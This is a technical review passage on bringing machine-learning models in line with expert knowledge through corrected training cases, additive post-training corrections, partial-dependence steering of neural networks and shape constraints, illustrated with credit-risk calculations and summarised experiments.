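For a linear model, one such copy is enough to repair a weight. Suppose a bank uses a linear model to predict the share of a loan that it will lose. It lost 0.40 of a loan to a borrower with four past-due payments, and the expert attributes 0.20 of this to the payments, compared with having none. The added copy has no past-due payments and the label 0.20. A linear model that fits both cases must satisfy

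0.40 = 4w + rest and 0.20 = 0 · w + rest

The other terms are the same in both equations because the other features are the same, so subtracting gives w = 0.20 / 4 = 0.05, whatever the model's weight was before. An unusually large loss on this loan would not change the result either, because it would raise both labels equally. With five features, one case and its five copies determine all five weights and the constant, if no feature was already at its baseline.

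This works only if the model fits these cases exactly. If thousands of other loans support a different weight, retraining produces a compromise between them and the new copies. To keep new cases and corrections in balance, Michiels and colleagues add another copy of the original case with each changed one.

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting published in 2019, also adds changed copies but keeps the original label, which amounts to setting R* = 0. This is right for a feature that should have no effect, such as a watermark in a photograph, but it also pushes the weight of a feature that should have an effect towards zero.

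### From a target curve to attributions

An expert who can give only the direction of an effect cannot say that past-due payments account for 0.20 of a loss. A target curve can supply such numbers, although Michiels and colleagues did not use one. If the baseline is no past-due payments, the attribution for k payments is t(k) − t(0), where t is the target curve. The isotonic target from the credit example gives the following values.

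| Past-due payments | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Attribution compared with no payments | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

Every applicant with two past-due payments would then get a copy with none and a label lower by 0.065. These copies push each applicant's ICE curve, not only the average curve, towards the shape of the target. They could correct the model for applicant C, but they would also weaken real interactions, for example if past-due payments are a worse sign for people with low incomes.

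Credit data pose another difficulty because the recorded outcomes are only 0 or 1. A borrower with two past-due payments who repaid has the label 0, so the copy would need the label −0.065, which is neither a class nor a probability. Michiels and colleagues point out that most classifiers need a class as the label, so one version of their method rounds the new label to 0 or 1. Here, rounding would give every copy the original's label, which would teach the model that past-due payments do not matter. For classification, the method can therefore express only effects large enough to change the class.

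### Tests with mostly simulated experts

Michiels and colleagues tested the method in an active-learning setting, in which the model receives a few newly labelled cases in each round. They compared it with CAIPI and with training on labels alone, and gave each method the same number of training cases by repeating cases where necessary.

With a linear model of five features and no noise, one fully explained case reduced the error to zero, as the equations predict, while CAIPI's error grew from round to round. In another test, a set of ten boosted trees trained on the full Boston Housing data provided both the labels and the correct attributions, and a second, untrained set of trees learned from them. Attributions raised sample efficiency by more than 100%, so the trees needed fewer than half as many queried cases to reach the same accuracy. CAIPI did worse than training on labels alone. The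 gain from attributions was above 50% in all experiments, which also included logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network.

Extra labels help explain these gains. In the simpler version, y − R* is the true value at a new point, so each correct attribution adds a correct label. A case with five attributions provides six different labelled points, while the label-only baseline received the same point many times. Sample efficiency is measured in cases, so this counts as one, although the expert did more work. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that correcting attributions might take longer than labelling extra cases.

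Their second version, which uses Shapley values, did worse than the simpler one on the housing data and with logistic regression. Five features give 32 combinations of actual and baseline values, but the Shapley values and the label provide only six equations. The method makes up for the missing equations by assuming that a feature has the same effect in every combination, so the added cases are wrong wherever features interact.

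Only one test used a person's knowledge. Michiels and colleagues turned the phrase "women and children first" into attributions for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with a 28-year-old man in second class with no siblings on board as the baseline. These rough attributions gave higher accuracy than CAIPI or labels alone. But the phrase is famous because it describes what happened on that ship, so this was an unusually easy case for an expert.

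### Correcting the predictions after training

The bank can also leave the model untouched and add a correction to each prediction. If A is the base model's partial dependence on past-due payments and t is the target, the corrected model for an applicant with v payments and other features z is

f_new(v, z) = f(v, z) + t(v) − A(v)

The correction is the same for all applicants with the same number of payments, so the new partial dependence is

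A_new(v) = (1/n) · [f(v, z₁) + … + f(v, zₙ)] + t(v) − A(v) = A(v) + t(v) − A(v) = t(v)

The new curve equals the target exactly. This follows mathematically from the linearity of averages, so it holds for any base model, including boosted trees.

| Past-due payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's curve | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Target | 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
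| Correction | 0 | −0.015 | +0.015 | −0.015 | +0.015 |

The predicted risk for an applicant with one past-due payment falls from 0.22 to 0.205. The average is now correct, but predictions for some applicants, such as C, can still fall where they should rise.

The correction only shifts the curves of other features, such as the partial dependence on income, up or down by the average correction, without changing their shapes. The bank can therefore correct several features separately without distorting any of their curves. If isotonic regression weights each value by its number of applicants, the average correction is zero, so the average prediction and the other curves do not change.

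The match is exact only for the applicants whose features went into the average. If the mix of applicants changes and features interact, the base model's curve changes and the old correction no longer fits. The bank can then recompute the correction without knowing any outcomes.

### Probabilities and log-odds

Adding a correction to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1. An applicant with one past-due payment and a predicted risk of 0.01, for example, would end up at −0.005. The bank can avoid this by making the correction in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converting the result back into a probability, which always stays between 0 and 1.

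But matching a curve of average log-odds does not guarantee matching the corresponding curve of average probabilities. For applicants A, B and C, the average log-odds are −1.905 at one past-due payment and −1.960 at two. Isotonic regression replaces both with −1.933, so the correction is about −0.028 at one payment and +0.028 at two. This flattens the curve of average log-odds, but the average probability still falls from 0.177 to 0.153, compared with 0.18 to 0.15 before the correction. The same change in log-odds changes a probability more near 0.5, where applicant C is, than near 0.

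For each number of payments, the bank searches numerically for the shift in log-odds that brings the average probability to the target. A larger shift always raises the average, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so exactly one shift works. Shifts of about −0.12 and +0.12 bring the three applicants' average to 0.165 at the two points. Every prediction remains a valid probability after the shift.

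### An additive correction for fairer lending

Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, use additive corrections for a different purpose. They work at Discover Financial Services, a US lender. American law forbids lenders to base decisions on attributes such as race or gender, but other features can act as substitutes for them. The method starts from a trained model f* and considers all models of the form

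f(x) = f*(x) − θ · w(x)

Here w(x) is a list of functions chosen in advance and θ is a list of weights. The functions can be curves of single features, small trees from the trained model or the model's own explanations. The expert's correction is the special case with a single function, A − t, and a weight of 1.

In this method, an optimiser chooses θ to minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty for bias, and no expert supplies a curve. One of the bias measures averages the difference in approval rates between two groups over all possible approval thresholds. For probability scores, the method measures bias on log-odds. The method needs data on each person's group while choosing θ, but not when the model is in use.

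The trained model stays fixed, so the optimiser needs gradients only with respect to θ. It can therefore correct boosted trees, even though their predictions change in jumps. It can also produce a range of models, from more accurate to less biased, without retraining.

US lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected, so Franks and Miroshnikov also need to explain the corrected model. If an explanation method is linear in the model, the new explanation equals the old one minus θ times the explanation of w. Shapley values and partial dependence both have this property. The credit curve moved exactly to its target because partial dependence is linear. Franks and Miroshnikov compare their method with two other post-training corrections on bias and accuracy. The experiments show that a lender can use additive corrections in practice, but not that correcting a model towards an expert's curve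 improves its predictions.

### Access, retraining and guarantees

| | Constrained training | Added cases | Additive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its training loss and its slopes | Its training procedure | Its predictions |
| Retraining | Two models in each round | Once per round of corrections | None |
| Data | Labelled and unlabelled cases | Labelled cases | Unlabelled cases |
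| Expert's input | A direction is enough | A number for each attribution, or a target curve | A target curve |
| Guarantee | A limit on violations in new cases if the model passes on the sample | Exact only for a linear model that fits the added cases | The average curve equals the target on the cases used |

A bank that buys its credit model from another company may be able to obtain predictions but not change the training, so it can use only the additive correction. This correction also satisfies two of the principles that Teso and colleagues list for systems that use feedback: the system should always act on what the user says, and the user should be able to undo a change easily. Retraining, by contrast, may follow the expert's statement only in part. The bank can undo the additive correction by removing five numbers.

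The additive correction, like an edit to a single curve of an additive model, can make predictions worse if the error it removes was offsetting another error. Retraining can adjust both errors. After an additive correction, the bank should therefore compare the corrected model's errors with the original model's on cases with known outcomes, even though it did not need those outcomes to compute the correction.

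## Training a network to match a partial dependence target, 2026

An additive correction gives a finished model the right average curve, but the rest of the model cannot adapt to the change. In July 2026, Claes and colleagues published steering, a method that trains a neural network on the target and the outcomes together. Unlike a hybrid, the network does not split its prediction into a formula and a remainder.

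### The loss

The network learns by reducing

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · target error

The prediction error is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes. The target error is the mean of [A(v) − t(v)]² over a set of feature values v, where A is the network's partial dependence and t is the target function. Claes and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the weight λ, so the target error counted a third as much as the prediction error, the same, or three times as much.

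Suppose the lending expert knows that risk rises in a straight line, and the target is the line 0.108 + 0.046k from the credit example.

| Past-due payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's curve | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Target | 0.108 | 0.154 | 0.200 | 0.246 | 0.292 |
| Gap | −0.008 | +0.026 | −0.050 | +0.054 | −0.022 |

The mean of the squared gaps is 0.0013. Every applicant has equal weight in the average predicted risk, so at two past-due payments the target error pushes all their predicted risks up with equal force. The prediction error counteracts this wherever the outcomes support the old curve. The final curve usually lies between the old curve and the target.

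### How the algorithm finds the constants

If the expert knows the exact function, the target stays the same throughout training. If she knows only its form, the algorithm estimates the constants as the network trains.

1. Fit the formula directly to the outcomes for 1,000 epochs.
2. Train the network for 50 epochs with the current formula as its target.
3. Keep the network fixed and adjust the formula's constants to bring the formula closer to the network's own partial dependence.
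4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 1,000 epochs have passed, then keep the version of the network with the lowest prediction error.

Step 3 is a single epoch of small adjustments, not a complete fit. The schedule allows only 19 of them, so the first fit matters a lot.

That first fit can be wrong when features are correlated. Suppose an unsteered network would learn a slope of 0.04 per past-due payment from the bank's data, but the direct fit gives 0.08 because applicants with many past-due payments also tend to have low incomes. If both parts of the loss influence the slope equally, the network settles at 0.06. A complete refit would then move the target to 0.06, which would move the network to 0.05. Further refits would bring both closer to 0.04, so the network would eventually determine the constants and the error from the first fit would fade. With small adjustments this takes longer, and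 training may end before the error is gone.

The steering algorithm would start from a target with the wrong direction in the straight-line problem from the 2025 hybrid paper, but the 2026 experiments do not include this problem. The hybrid method of Claes and colleagues avoids the difficulty because its first constants come from a flexible model. In the 2026 paper, they list better ways of finding the first target as future work.

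### Observed values or an even grid

The modeller also has to choose the values v at which the target applies. One option is the values in the training data. With the 100 applicants from the isotonic regression example, the squared gap at zero past-due payments then has a weight of 50% in the target error, and the squared gap at four has a weight of 3%. The other option is an even grid, which gives each of the five values a weight of 20%. The target error in the table is 0.0013 on the grid and 0.0007 at the observed values, because the largest gaps are at values that few applicants have.

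A grid can also include values that no applicant has, such as six past-due payments, because the network can make predictions for such cases and the target error can be calculated without outcomes. Claes and colleagues used 256 grid points for one feature and a 25 by 25 grid for two.

They tested four settings, pairing each option with known constants and with fitted ones, and compared them with ordinary training. The table lists the forms they supplied, without the constant for the height. In a second series of tests, they removed part of the range from the training data and checked how well the networks predicted there.

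| Problem | Known form | Training set sizes | Removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, sine term | a·sin(b·x₀x₁) | 300, 150, 50 | x₀ above 0.75 |
| Friedman, squared term | a·(x₂ − b)² | 300, 150, 50 | x₂ above 0.75 |
| Friedman, linear terms | a·x₃ + b·x₄ | 300, 150, 50 | x₃ above 0.75 |
| Product | a·x₀³·cos(b·x₀) | 300, 150, 50 | x₀ beyond ±1.25 |
| Concrete strength | a·ln(age) | 100, 50, 25 | ages above 15 days |
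| pH of inland waters | a·ln(alkalinity) | 100, 50, 25 | alkalinity above 250 |
| Pendulum | −a·sin(angle) | 50, 25, 10 trajectories | starting angles beyond ±135° |

Claes and colleagues chose λ and the learning rate by the prediction error on validation data. In the second series, these data also lacked the removed range, so the team could not tune the networks for it. They describe the ten repetitions on the artificial problems as different starting points for the network, not new samples of cases, so the spread of the results probably understates how much a different sample of 50 cases would change them. For the two real data sets, they drew 20 different splits. They report nearly all results as box plots, without listing the values.

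### Results on the artificial problems

On the Friedman problem, steering with the sine term reduced both the prediction error and the distance from the true partial dependence at every sample size. A grid with known constants worked best. A grid with fitted constants did about as well as known constants at observed values, and better with only 50 cases. Fifty cases leave large parts of the square spanned by x₀ and x₁ empty, and an approximate target there apparently helped more than an exact target at the observed values alone. When the training data stopped at x₀ = 0.75, steering also reduced the errors beyond that point, and did so more with a grid than with observed values.

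In the product problem, the outcome is

y = 15·x₀³·cos(πx₀) · (x₁ − 1)²/2 + noise

The second factor averages 0.75, so the true partial dependence is 11.25·x₀³·cos(πx₀). The effect is multiplicative, so it keeps its form. With 50 cases, networks steered at observed values predicted about as well as an unsteered network with 300. Those steered on a grid predicted much better. The grid with fitted constants sometimes gave better predictions than the grid with the true constants, although its curve was slightly less accurate. Claes and colleagues think an adjustable target leaves the network more freedom to reduce its prediction error.

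The advantage of steering depended on the edges of the range, where the curve varies most. When the team trained on values of x₀ between −1.25 and 1.25, ordinary training with 150 or 300 cases did as well as steering inside this range, and sometimes better. Outside the range, steering on a grid was far more accurate than ordinary training, while steering at observed values barely improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

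The inputs of the product problem are correlated, which usually makes partial dependence less trustworthy. Claes and colleagues argue that this does no harm here because they supply the true form of the curve, though an expert with real data would be less sure of that form. They also suggest that steering could make a network rely on the feature itself instead of its correlated substitutes, but they did not test this separately.

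Steering barely helped with the linear terms of the Friedman problem. Even with 50 cases, an unsteered network had nearly the right partial dependence. Its distance from the true one was about 0.8, and the distances for the sine and squared terms were two to five times as large. A straight-line target with fitted constants can only remove bends, and this network had few. Expert knowledge adds little when the network can easily learn the same thing from the data. When the training data covered x₃ only up to 0.75, steering helped slightly, and targets with known constants gave consistently better curves than ordinary training. Ordinary training got the direction of the effect right but its size wrong.

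### Concrete, inland waters and a pendulum

Concrete hardens quickly at first and then more slowly. For the concrete data from the hybrid tests, Claes and colleagues followed the paper that introduced the data and assumed that strength grows with the logarithm of age. Steering reduced the prediction error with 25 and 50 training cases, but not with 100.

The result was clearer when they trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on 706 older samples. Steering on a grid was far more accurate than ordinary training at all three sizes, and almost as accurate as when the training data covered all ages. Steering at observed values was no better than ordinary training overall and was worse with few cases. If the grid is evenly spaced from 1 to 365 days, only 10 of its 256 points fall within the first 15 days, so nearly all the steering happens where there are no training data, and the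 logarithm determines how the curve continues there.

The other real data set has 1,017,498 records of inland waters around the world. The network predicts pH from features of the surrounding land and from alkalinity, the water's capacity to neutralise acid. Claes and colleagues again assumed a logarithmic relationship, this time between alkalinity and pH. Steering helped most with small training sets. The researchers then trained networks on waters with an alkalinity below 250 microequivalents per litre and tested them on higher values, typically up to 8,000. Steering on a grid again worked far better than ordinary training, while steering at observed values produced the worst networks.

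This second example is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The data set's title describes its pH and alkalinity values as estimates. If its makers used a logarithm to derive one from the other, the network may only have recovered their formula.

For the pendulum, the known form is again gravity's contribution to the acceleration. Each training trajectory lasts 20 seconds. The first target comes from fitting a frictionless pendulum to these trajectories, so it is only a rough starting point.

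With 50 trajectories, steering made a moderate difference to the predictions. With 25, a network steered on a grid with known constants predicted about as well as one trained ordinarily with 50. Fitted constants gave similar but less consistent results. Steering at observed values improved the partial dependence when trajectories were few, but hardly improved the predicted motion. For starting angles beyond those in training, steering on a grid clearly improved both.

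### Comparison with hybrid models

Claes and colleagues also compared steering with their own 2025 partial dependence hybrid and with APHYNITY, a hybrid that Yin and colleagues published in 2021. APHYNITY trains the formula and a network together and keeps the network's contribution as small as possible. The table summarises the comparison.

| Problem | Within the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
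| Friedman, sine term | Both hybrids best | Hybrids robust with 150 or 300 cases; with 50, steering on a grid nearly caught up with APHYNITY |
| Product | Hybrids slightly better than ordinary training; steering on a grid far ahead | Steering on a grid best |
| Concrete strength | Hybrids and steering about equal | APHYNITY no better than ordinary training; partial dependence hybrid slightly behind steering on a grid |
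| pH of inland waters | Hybrids better than ordinary training | Steering on a grid far ahead of both hybrids |

The Friedman problem suits hybrids because its terms are added together and its inputs are independent. In the product problem, the effect of x₀ depends on x₁, and a formula that contains only x₀ cannot represent that dependence. The hybrid's network has to correct the formula for each value of x₁, while a steered network can learn the product directly.

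On the concrete data, APHYNITY's partial dependence stopped looking logarithmic after 15 days, even though the model contains a logarithm that holds for every age. Its network could add anything beyond 15 days, and no training case corrected it. Steering on a grid controls the sum of all effects, including at those ages.

Much of steering's lead over the hybrids comes from the grid. Without it, steering did no better than APHYNITY on older concrete, and worse than both hybrids on waters with high alkalinity. Penalising a hybrid's partial dependence on the same grid might narrow the gap, but Claes and colleagues did not include such a model.

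### When the expert's formula is wrong

Two further tests used formulas that cannot equal the true curve. In the Friedman problem, the true term is 10·sin(πx₀x₁), and the expert is assumed to know only that the effect is periodic. The supplied formula is a sum of three sine and three cosine waves that all repeat whenever x₀x₁ grows by 1, while the true wave repeats only when x₀x₁ grows by 2.

Networks steered with the wrong formula did as well as those steered with the right form and fitted constants, and better with 50 cases. The right form has a constant inside the sine that is hard to estimate from few cases, while the wrong formula fixes all its frequencies in advance. The wrong formula can also come close to the right curve, which rises from 0 to 10 and falls back. The product x₀x₁ only runs from 0 to 1, and over that range the six waves stay within about 0.9 of the curve with suitable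 constants.

The second test assumes knowledge closer to what most experts can state. Claes and colleagues imagined an expert who knows only that concrete gets stronger with age along a concave curve, and who writes this as a·√age + b. When the training data covered all ages, steering with the square root was no better than ordinary training. When the data stopped at 15 days, steering on a grid with the square root predicted the strength of older concrete almost as well as with the logarithm.

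The second finding is surprising because the two functions diverge quickly. A square root scaled to agree with ln(age) at 1 and 15 days is 21% higher at 28 days and almost three times as high at 365 days. Laboratories commonly test concrete at 28 days, so many of the test cases may fall where the error is still moderate. The network also does not match its target exactly. Beyond 15 days, a network steered by a wrong formula that levels off still did better than an unsteered one, but the result would probably be worse if most test cases were a year old.

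### Computing cost

Each point of the partial dependence curve requires one prediction for every training case. With 300 cases and 256 grid points, the whole curve takes 76,800 predictions, compared with 300 for the prediction error. The algorithm reduces the computation by drawing a random batch of grid points at a time. Claes and colleagues do not consider the amount of computation a serious problem, since the method is meant for small data sets.

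For larger data sets, they suggest averaging over a random sample of n cases. The estimated curve is then still correct on average, as they point out, but the squared gap is not. Its expected value is roughly

(A − t)² + variance of the predictions / n

The second term makes the loss smaller when the network predicts similar values for everyone. If applicants' predicted risks have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the sample contains 50 applicants, this term is 0.00045, about a third of the target error in the credit example. With 1,000 applicants it is 0.00002. The bank should therefore not make the sample too small.

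### Errors that the target takes over from the model

Constants fitted to a network can be wrong because the network is wrong. The squared term of the Friedman problem, 20·(x₂ − 0.5)², is the clearest example. With 50 cases spread over the whole range, ordinary training produced a nearly straight curve instead of a parabola, so a formula fitted to that network would have almost no curvature.

When the training data stopped at x₂ = 0.75, it covered the falling side of the parabola but little of the rising side. The true term rises only from 0 to 1.25 between 0.5 and 0.75, about as much as the random noise, and then reaches 5 at the edge of the full range. With 50 cases, neither setting with fitted constants gave a good curve beyond 0.75. With fitted constants, the grid made the network follow its target there, but the target was wrong. Known constants on a grid gave the least bad curve.

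More data reduced the problem. With 300 cases, using a grid with fitted constants gave about as good a curve as using known constants at observed values. With 150, the average over ten runs was even closer to the true parabola, although single runs varied more. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but a bank that trains only one network would not get this benefit.

The logarithm did much better on older concrete, probably because its shape is fixed and the data determine only its scale and height. A modeller cannot detect a bad target outside the restricted range using validation data from that same range, but can repeat the fit on different random samples of the training data. If the resulting formulas disagree beyond the observed range, the grid should not extend there.

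### Steering with a shape alone

In all these tests, the expert supplies a formula, but the lending expert knows only that risk should not fall. For future work, Claes and colleagues suggest using a fitted model to approximate the target when the curve's shape is not explicitly known. Isotonic regression could supply such a target while still using what the expert knows. The algorithm might then proceed as follows.

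1. Train the network on the outcomes alone and compute its partial dependence.
2. Apply isotonic regression to the curve to obtain the target.
3. Train the network for 50 epochs with this target in the loss.
4. Compute the new partial dependence, apply isotonic regression again and return to step 3.

Isotonic regression needs no gradual adjustment, so each refit would be complete. For an effect that levels off, a least-squares fit under the corresponding inequalities could replace isotonic regression. Claes and colleagues did not test any such target, and as of October 2026 nobody else appears to have published a test of one.

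One weakness is that training can shrink a dip in the network's curve without removing it. The curve falls from 0.18 to 0.15 between one and two past-due payments, and the target is 0.165 at both. If the outcomes and the target have equal influence, the network ends up halfway, at 0.1725 and 0.1575. Isotonic regression maps both values to 0.165 again, so the target stays the same and a dip of 0.015 remains. If the target has three times the influence, the dip is still 0.0075. An additive correction after training could remove the rest.

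Another weakness is that where the curve already rises, isotonic regression returns the network's own values, so the target error is zero and nothing keeps the curve from falling again later in training. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, describe the same problem for constraints on a network's slope. They show that if the target is always the nearest allowed slope, the squared gap between the slope and its target is the same as an ordinary squared penalty on violations. This penalty vanishes as soon as the slope is allowed, and further training on the outcomes can make the slope negative again.

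The experiment trained networks on 100 noisy observations of a function with one input, requiring the prediction to increase with the input. This requirement is hard to meet because the true function falls slightly in the middle. The experiment used 100 random seeds and checked the slope at 10,000 points after training. The table gives averages in every results column except the first. The last column is the mean absolute error on the training data.

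| Method | Runs without violations | Points with a violation | Largest violation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 100 | 24% | 1.2 | 0.078 |
| Penalty on violations | 2 of 100 | 0.6% | 0.0003 | 0.092 |
| Second network as target | 100 of 100 | 0% | 0 | 0.096 |
| Network built to be monotone | 100 of 100 | 0% | 0 | 0.085 |

The penalty in this test grew in proportion to the violation, not its square, so it is not exactly equivalent to an isotonic target. It almost never removed every violation, but those that remained were tiny. A bank could probably accept them, but even slight violations cause trouble in option pricing, which Wiedemann and colleagues work on.

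They add a second network that can only produce allowed slopes and train it to match the slopes of the first. Because the second network has limited flexibility, it never matches them perfectly, and the small remaining gap keeps pulling the first network towards allowed slopes. For partial dependence, a smooth increasing curve with few adjustable parts might work better than isotonic regression, but this is also untested. With three inputs, their method began to leave violations in some runs, because the checkpoints become sparse as inputs are added. A target for a single feature's partial dependence would avoid this problem, since a grid can cover one feature densely.

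An isotonic target would also lose most of the benefit outside the training range. The logarithm gives a value for how strong concrete should be after a year, while isotonic regression only removes decreases from the network's predictions. If the network's curve rises steeply after 15 days, so does the target. A statement that the effect levels off is more useful, because each step may then be no larger than the one before. The target can still continue as a straight line, though, which is too steep for concrete.

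If the base model's curve runs entirely in the wrong direction, the isotonic target is flat. An older method, from Wakasugi's 2021 paper *Sensitivity Direction Learning with Neural Networks Using Domain Knowledge as Soft Shape Constraints*, avoids this by having the expert set a minimum slope. It fits a straight line to the ICE curve of every case in a training batch, and the loss includes the square of any shortfall between each line's slope and the minimum. For convex and concave effects, the method instead limits how the slope changes and where the curve turns.

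Wakasugi selected training data in which a known relationship was reversed. For example, bicycle rentals rise with temperature in the full data but fall as temperature rises on the selected days. The table shows the root-mean-square error on test data from the full range. The direction-only model is an ensemble of lattices, a model class that can guarantee the direction of a relationship but has no setting for a minimum slope.

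| Data | Ordinary network | Direction only | Network with minimum slope | Linear regression with minimum slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Power plant output | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Next day's highest temperature | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Specifying only a direction helped, but specifying a minimum slope helped more, especially for the power plant. But Wakasugi tried 15 minimum slopes and reported the one with the lowest test error, an advantage an expert would not have. Plain linear regression with the same kind of constraint did about as well as the network, so most of the gain came from the minimum slope, not the training method. When the right slope is unknown, Wakasugi recommends a small one, because too large a value can harm the predictions. Training took roughly 12 times longer than for an ordinary network.

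Another experiment shows how easily such a loss overrides the data. The outcome rose with all five features in 200 artificial cases, but Wakasugi specified a falling effect for one feature, a convex effect for another and a concave effect for a third. The trained network had all the requested shapes.

For a single monotone feature, *Prediction Rule Reshaping* also uses isotonic regression, but applies it to each case's ICE curve after training, without changing the model. Applicant C's predicted risk of 0.39 at one past-due payment and 0.28 at two would become 0.335 at both, while the rising curves of applicants A and B would stay as they are. The average would then be 0.162 at one payment and 0.168 at two, whereas isotonic regression on the average curve gives 0.165 at both.

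The paper tested this on random forests for four data sets, and accuracy hardly changed. For instance, the average error in predicting house prices stayed at 2.594%, and the share of emails classified correctly as spam or not stayed at 95.4%. The averages of such reshaped curves could serve as a target for steering, but the bank would do better to use the curves themselves, because a network can match an average without making any single applicant's curve monotone. Claes and colleagues propose ICE curves as a future extension of their method, for cases where opposite effects cancel in the average.

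## When a correct curve does not mean a correct model, 2023 to 2026

An expert's rule usually applies to each case, but partial dependence averages over many cases, so a model can have exactly the right average curve and still break the rule for many applicants.

### Rising on average, falling for one case in five

Suppose a model's prediction rises by one unit for each unit of a feature in 80% of cases and falls by one unit in the other 20%. The partial dependence then has the slope

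0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−1) = 0.6

The curve rises everywhere, so the expert has no reason to object to it, even though one case in five violates her rule. The curve has no dips for isotonic regression to remove, so neither an additive correction nor steering would address the violations.

An expert who knew that the slope should be 1 would at least notice that the curve is too flat. But an additive correction changes all cases by the same amount, so the two groups remain as far apart as before.

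| Correction | Slope for the 80% | Slope for the 20% | Average slope | Cases that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or isotonic regression on the average curve | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Additive, to a target slope of 1 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Additive, to a target slope of 1.6 | +2 | 0 | 1.6 | none |
| Isotonic regression on each ICE curve | +1 | 0 | 0.8 | none |

With a target slope of 1, the average slope is right, but each person's slope is wrong. An additive correction removes the violations only if it is large enough to double the slope for the 80% whose slope already had the right direction. Reshaping each ICE curve, as *Prediction Rule Reshaping* does, leaves the curves of those 80% unchanged, but it only flattens the others.

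The share of violations can be much higher than one in five. If 90% of the individual curves fall with a slope of −0.1 and 10% rise with a slope of 1, the average slope is +0.01. A rising partial dependence curve therefore sets no useful limit on how many individual predictions fall.

### Checking and constraining individual curves

The obvious remedy is to look at the ICE curves too. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) says partial dependence is a useful summary if the ICE curves follow a similar pattern. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) points out that different slopes mean the feature's effect depends on the other features. It shifts all curves so that they meet at the centre of the input range, which makes different slopes easy to see. In the 80/20 example,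 the shifted curves would form an X.

This check takes almost no extra computation. As *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) explains, partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves, so anyone who computes partial dependence has already computed the curves. For a feature with many values, the paper suggests using only the deciles, the nine values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. This is faster but can miss a dip between two deciles.

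Averages for subgroups are easier to read than a thousand separate curves. If the 20% of applicants whose curves fall are all self-employed, two partial dependence curves, one for each type of employment, would reveal the problem. But someone has to think of splitting the applicants by employment. If the falling curves depend on a combination of income, age and loan size, each subgroup may contain enough rising curves that its average still rises.

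Constraining every ICE curve demands more than checking them, because the expert must be right about every case. A penalty on the average compares one number with the target at each feature value, while a penalty on ICE curves compares one number per case. Both use the same predictions, so the amount of computation hardly grows, but the condition on ICE curves is much stricter. For example, a higher dose of a drug may help most patients but harm those with weak kidneys. If a doctor's rule describes the average patient, enforcing it for each patient would remove the model's correct prediction of harm for those with weak kidneys.

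### Why correlated features lead to unlikely cases

Apley objects that partial dependence relies on predictions for unlikely cases. These predictions can reverse the curve's direction. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants and uses only two features, past-due payments and credit score, which are strongly related.

| Past-due payments | Credit score | Applicants | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
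| None | High | 45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| None | Low | 5 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Several | High | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Several | Low | 45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model is right for 90 applicants and far off for the ten with unusual combinations, from whom it could learn little. To compute the partial dependence, the bank first sets past-due payments to "none" for everyone. The 50 predictions for a high score and the 50 for a low one then average (0.05 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.25. Setting the feature to "several" gives (0.05 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.225. The curve therefore falls, although the true risks would make it rise from 0.10 to 0.325.

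Half of the 200 predictions used to compute this curve are for the two rare combinations, which describe only a tenth of the applicants. The model's errors on these combinations have little effect on its accuracy but determine the direction of the curve.

An expert who knew the true curve could still make the model's predictions worse by correcting its curve. To reach the true values of 0.10 and 0.325, an additive correction would lower every prediction for applicants with no past-due payments by 0.15 and raise every other prediction by 0.10. The curve would then be correct, but 45 good applicants would have a predicted risk of −0.10, and the mean squared distance between predicted and true risks would grow from 0.0065 to 0.0163. Working in log-odds would avoid the negative risks but would still change predictions that were already correct.

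Training on the target and the outcomes together could do better here. The outcomes of the 90 typical applicants fix the network's predictions for them, so it can match the target only by predicting the true risks, 0.15 and 0.25, for the rare combinations. With more features, many sets of predictions would match the same average, and most of them would be wrong.

This repair also depends on a correct target. Correlated inputs did little harm in the product problem of Claes and colleagues, where the supplied form was correct. In the bank's case, isotonic regression on the model's own falling curve would give a flat target of 0.2375. Matching it would leave the predictions for the rare combinations at 0.425 and 0.075, almost as wrong as before.

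### Rebuilding a model from its curves

If a model's curves describe it well, we should be able to use them to predict the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested this for four explanation methods in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. For each new case, they read the height of each feature's curve at the case's value for that feature, added up the heights and adjusted the overall level. They measured how much of the variation in the model's predictions this sum reproduced (R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average).

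Partial dependence and accumulated local effects already come as curves. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases by feature value into 20 groups and averaged the SHAP or LIME values in each. LIME approximates the model around a single case with a simple linear formula. The study used 13 real data sets and four types of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. In the second column of results, each curve can be stretched or shrunk by one fitted factor.

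| Explanation | R², curves as they are | R², curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

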